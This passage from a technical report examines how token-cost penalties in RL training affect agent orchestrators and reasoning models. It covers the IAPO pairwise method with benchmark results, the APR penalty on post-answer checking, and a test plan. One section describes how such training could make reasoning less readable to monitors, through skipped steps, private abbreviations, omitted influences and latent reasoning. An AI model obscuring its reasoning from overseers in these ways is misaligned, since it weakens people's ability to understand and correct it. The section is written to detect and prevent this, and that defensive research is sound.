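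−0.05 + q · (0.30 − 0.05)

to the expected return. This is positive only if q is above 0.2. An untrained orchestrator that picks among eight roles at random makes the right second call only about one time in eight, so the updates make the first call rarer. They also make the second call more likely whenever the first has happened, so the outcome depends on which change is faster. Doubling λ raises the threshold for q from 0.2 to 0.5, which makes the orchestrator more likely to lose the pair.

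Liu and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, analyse this problem for an orchestrator that maximises task reward minus λ times the cost of its calls. They show that the effect of changing a policy is an exact sum:

change in return = effects of single decisions + effects of pairs + effects of triples + …

Let ρ_t be the new policy's probability of the choice at step t divided by the old policy's. The single-decision term sums (ρ_t − 1) · A_t over all steps, where A_t is the advantage of the choice. The pair term sums (ρ_s − 1) · (ρ_t − 1) · A_t over every pair of steps s < t. Standard training uses only the single-decision term, which gives the right direction for a very small update but misses gains that come from changing two decisions together.

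Their simplest test has two yes-or-no decisions. The reward is 1 if both are yes, −1 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. If each decision is yes less than a third of the time, making yes more likely for just one of them lowers the average reward. Gradual training then ends with no for both decisions and a reward of 0, although yes for both would give 1.

The method that they propose, IAPO, optimises the single and pair terms together. It accepts an update only if fresh rollouts show with high confidence that the return will improve. They tested it on three small tasks where they could calculate every outcome:

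- In the two-decision task, starting from a probability of one third, the single-decision score saw no reason to move. Adding pairs gave the best available gain, 0.148.
- In a task where either of two yeses can substitute for the other, the single-decision score overshot and gained 0.006. Adding pairs gave 0.010.
- In a task that needs at least three yeses out of six, at a charge of 0.05 each, the pair method could certify a gain of only 0.087. A second statistic, which covers combinations of every size, raised this to 0.356.

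In 6,000 validation runs, IAPO never accepted a harmful update.

Liu and Xiong then built long versions of five benchmarks by hiding each problem among 30 to 90 others. The orchestrator makes up to five decisions, or four on the two programming benchmarks, and every agent that calls a language model uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The reward is accuracy minus λ for every 32,768 tokens. They used λ = 0.076 and λ = 1, which deduct 0.0023 and 0.031 per thousand tokens. With the smaller value, an extra revision of about 1,500 tokens raises the reward if it adds more than 0.35 percentage points of accuracy. The table gives accuracy and tokens for one attempt per problem, both for IAPO and for a version without the pair term.

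| Benchmark | λ = 0.076, with pairs | λ = 0.076, no pairs | λ = 1, with pairs | λ = 1, no pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1%, 5,600 | 77.4%, 9,700 | 79.3%, 4,000 | 66.4%, 4,300 |
| MATH | 37.7%, 5,600 | 37.6%, 15,200 | 39.0%, 1,000 | 36.4%, 1,200 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 69.2%, 11,500 | 67.9%, 20,100 | 59.8%, 1,000 | 60.3%, 800 |
| MBPP (programming) | 81.1%, 5,100 | 63.8%, 15,700 | 78.2%, 1,100 | 75.3%, 1,600 |
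| HumanEval (programming) | 83.7%, 9,900 | 76.5%, 18,100 | 77.0%, 5,600 | 64.1%, 7,300 |

The largest difference at λ = 0.076 is 17.3 points on MBPP, and the plans explain it. All four programming runs with the pair term used an agent that tests and repairs a program, which helps only after another agent has written one. The runs without the pair term never proposed using this agent and called additional programmer agents that read the whole document.

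An agent that analyses evidence followed the same pattern. It lowered accuracy on every benchmark when used alone, but raised accuracy when called after the evidence finder. All seven runs with pairs on mathematics and reading used this combination at λ = 0.076, and none of the runs without pairs did. The plans without pairs used about two to three times as many tokens at this λ, so losing the combination didn't save compute.

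IAPO's lower score on DROP at the higher λ has a different cause, the trade-off weight itself. Raising λ from 0.076 to 1 lowered the score by 9.4 points and saved 10,500 tokens, a loss of 0.9 points per thousand tokens saved. At λ = 1, the objective counts a thousand tokens as equal to 3.1 points, so it favours the plan that uses fewer tokens.

At the same token budget as the strongest competing system, IAPO with λ = 0.076 and voting over several attempts scored 9.7 points higher on MBPP, 3.6 higher on DROP and 2.3 higher on GSM8K, and about the same on MATH and HumanEval. The comparison favours IAPO because the competing systems had no evidence finder and had to read the whole document. The token counts also exclude training, which used about 170 million tokens for one MBPP run.

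The comparison without pairs is fairer because both versions had the same agents. But each run made only one round of updates from a random policy, and the pair term also helped choose which plans to try. Ordinary training over many small updates might find some of these combinations. Liu and Xiong also report no run with λ = 0, so their results show that orchestrators can miss combinations, but not how often a compute charge is the cause.

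In the logs, the sign is a helper whose calls fall to almost zero before the orchestrator has often tried it with a suitable partner. To test for a lost combination, the developer runs the same held-out tasks with neither helper, each one alone, and both, and calculates

interaction = both − first alone − second alone + neither

where each term is accuracy minus the charge. A large positive interaction, together with a return for both that beats the learned policy, means that the orchestrator has lost something useful. Eight roles make 56 ordered pairs, so it makes sense to start with pairs where one agent reads the other's output.

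### Cutting useful checks along with repetition

Reasoning models often check an answer several times after reaching it. A length penalty should remove some of this repeated checking, but it may also remove checks that catch mistakes. *APR* separates process verification, which checks steps before the model has a full answer, from outcome verification, which rechecks an answer the model has already reached. The paper marks the point where the final answer first appears and penalizes only the reasoning after it.

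Text after the first complete answer makes up an average of 39.8% of the reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's correct responses and 42.5% in its wrong ones. On MATH-500, the model's first complete answer matched its final one in 95.78% of cases. *APR* concludes that the later text adds almost nothing.

The 4.22% of cases in which the answer changed still matter to a developer who puts accuracy first. If every change went from wrong to right, checking would add 4.2 points of accuracy. The paper's training rollouts averaged about 1,400 tokens after the first answer. At that length, the accuracy gain could outweigh the token penalty for any λ below about 0.03 per thousand tokens. The true limit is probably lower, because some changes may go from right to wrong.

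*APR* doesn't charge for a check that finds a mistake, because charging then starts at the corrected answer. But the decision to check comes before the result. Suppose the model's first answer is right 80% of the time and a 1,400-token check would correct another 4%. At the paper's lower rate of 0.0002 per token, a check that confirms a correct answer reduces the reward by 0.28. The expected reward is then 0.80 without checking and 0.62 with it, so the best policy never checks.

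In practice, the trained 1.5B model lost little accuracy on MATH-500, scoring 84.7% compared with 85.1% before training, and it used half as many tokens. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 19.2% to 29.0%, but the tests capped responses at 8,192 tokens, and 73% of the original model's AIME responses were unfinished at that point. Much of the gain may therefore come from finishing more responses within the limit.

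Penalties on the whole response are less selective. After training, text after the first answer made up 14.2% of the *APR* model's reasoning, compared with 20% to 28% for five models trained with other methods. *APR* removed the most repetition but did not produce the most accurate model, since *DLER*, one of the other five, was more accurate.

Tan and colleagues take a milder approach. They use a separate model to find where a correct answer first appears. They give the reasoning after that point less credit the more phrases there are that signal rechecking or a new approach. With four such phrases, the later tokens get 57% of the usual credit, and the minimum is half. Training still reinforces these tokens when the answer is correct, but less than the ones that led to the answer.

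A developer can check whether the penalty has stopped a model from correcting itself by recording the accuracy of its first complete answer and of its final one. If the gap shrinks while the accuracy of the first answer stays the same, the model has stopped correcting itself. A stronger test is to insert an error into a partly finished solution and measure how often the model notices it, before and after training with the penalty. Inserting some errors before the first complete answer also tests whether the model still checks its intermediate steps.

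### Reasoning that is harder to read or monitor

Developers and automated monitors read a model's reasoning to find out why it acted as it did. If a sentence helps these readers but has an accuracy gain of zero, then under the break-even rule a per-token charge with any positive λ favours removing it. The model might then skip steps, use private abbreviations or stop mentioning what influenced its answer.

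There is little direct evidence on whether length penalties have this effect. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) list compression of the reasoning among several training pressures that can weaken the link between what a model writes and what it does. They trained models to increase the mutual information between reasoning and output, which measures how much one reveals about the other. In three models with degraded reasoning, this restored most or all of a monitor's lost performance. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models whose reasoning had not been degraded. The results suggest that the damage can be repaired, but they don't show how much damage an ordinary length penalty causes.

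Shorter reasoning could also be easier to monitor. If about 40% of a response repeats an answer the model has already reached, as *APR* found, removing the repetition shortens the text without removing any reasons. This is an inference from the structure of the text, which *APR* did not test with a monitor. *Selective Latent Thinking* compresses further by replacing part of the written reasoning with internal states, which a person can't read directly.

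Possible warning signs are increases in invented abbreviations, mixed languages and answers that don't follow from the written steps. Zhu and Li describe ICBench, a benchmark that measures a model's inconsistency before and after efficiency training. A developer can also ask another model to predict the answer or next action from the reasoning alone, then compare how often it succeeds with reasoning from the penalised model and from one trained without the penalty. Another test is to add a misleading hint to the prompt and count how often the reasoning mentions the hint when the answer follows it. Developers should run these tests after the last stage of training, because a later length penalty could undo an earlier improvement.

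### A test plan

These tests depend on a fair comparison, which needs the following:

1. Train a run with λ = 0 and the same data, length limit and number of steps. The original model is not an adequate baseline, since training alone can shorten responses.
2. Repeat each setting with several random seeds. One of two correct-only runs with the same settings collapsed in Lee and colleagues' experiments. If a setting collapses 30% of the time, three runs have a 34% chance of missing the problem, while eight have a 6% chance.
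3. Compare runs at the same number of training tokens as well as the same number of steps, because a run with shorter responses learns from less text.
4. Stop the λ = 0 model at several lengths and make it answer at once. The penalised model should be more accurate than this baseline at the same average length, or the training has gained nothing. The baseline can be strong. Across four test sets in *APR*, an average of 23.2% of the responses that ran out of tokens already contained the correct answer.
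5. Plot the full distribution of lengths, separately for correct and wrong answers. An average of 1,000 tokens can mean that every response takes 1,000, or that 90% take 100 and the rest take 9,100. The shares of almost empty responses and of responses at the limit deserve their own entries in the log.
6. Test on unfamiliar tasks, including some where the costly behaviour is the only way to succeed. Jayarao and colleagues used nine languages that were absent from training. On low-resource multiple-choice questions, the gated penalty kept 94% of the gain from free tool use, while the flat penalty and OTC kept at most 12%. They also invented two languages that the model could not have seen before, so that it had to call the translator to understand the question.
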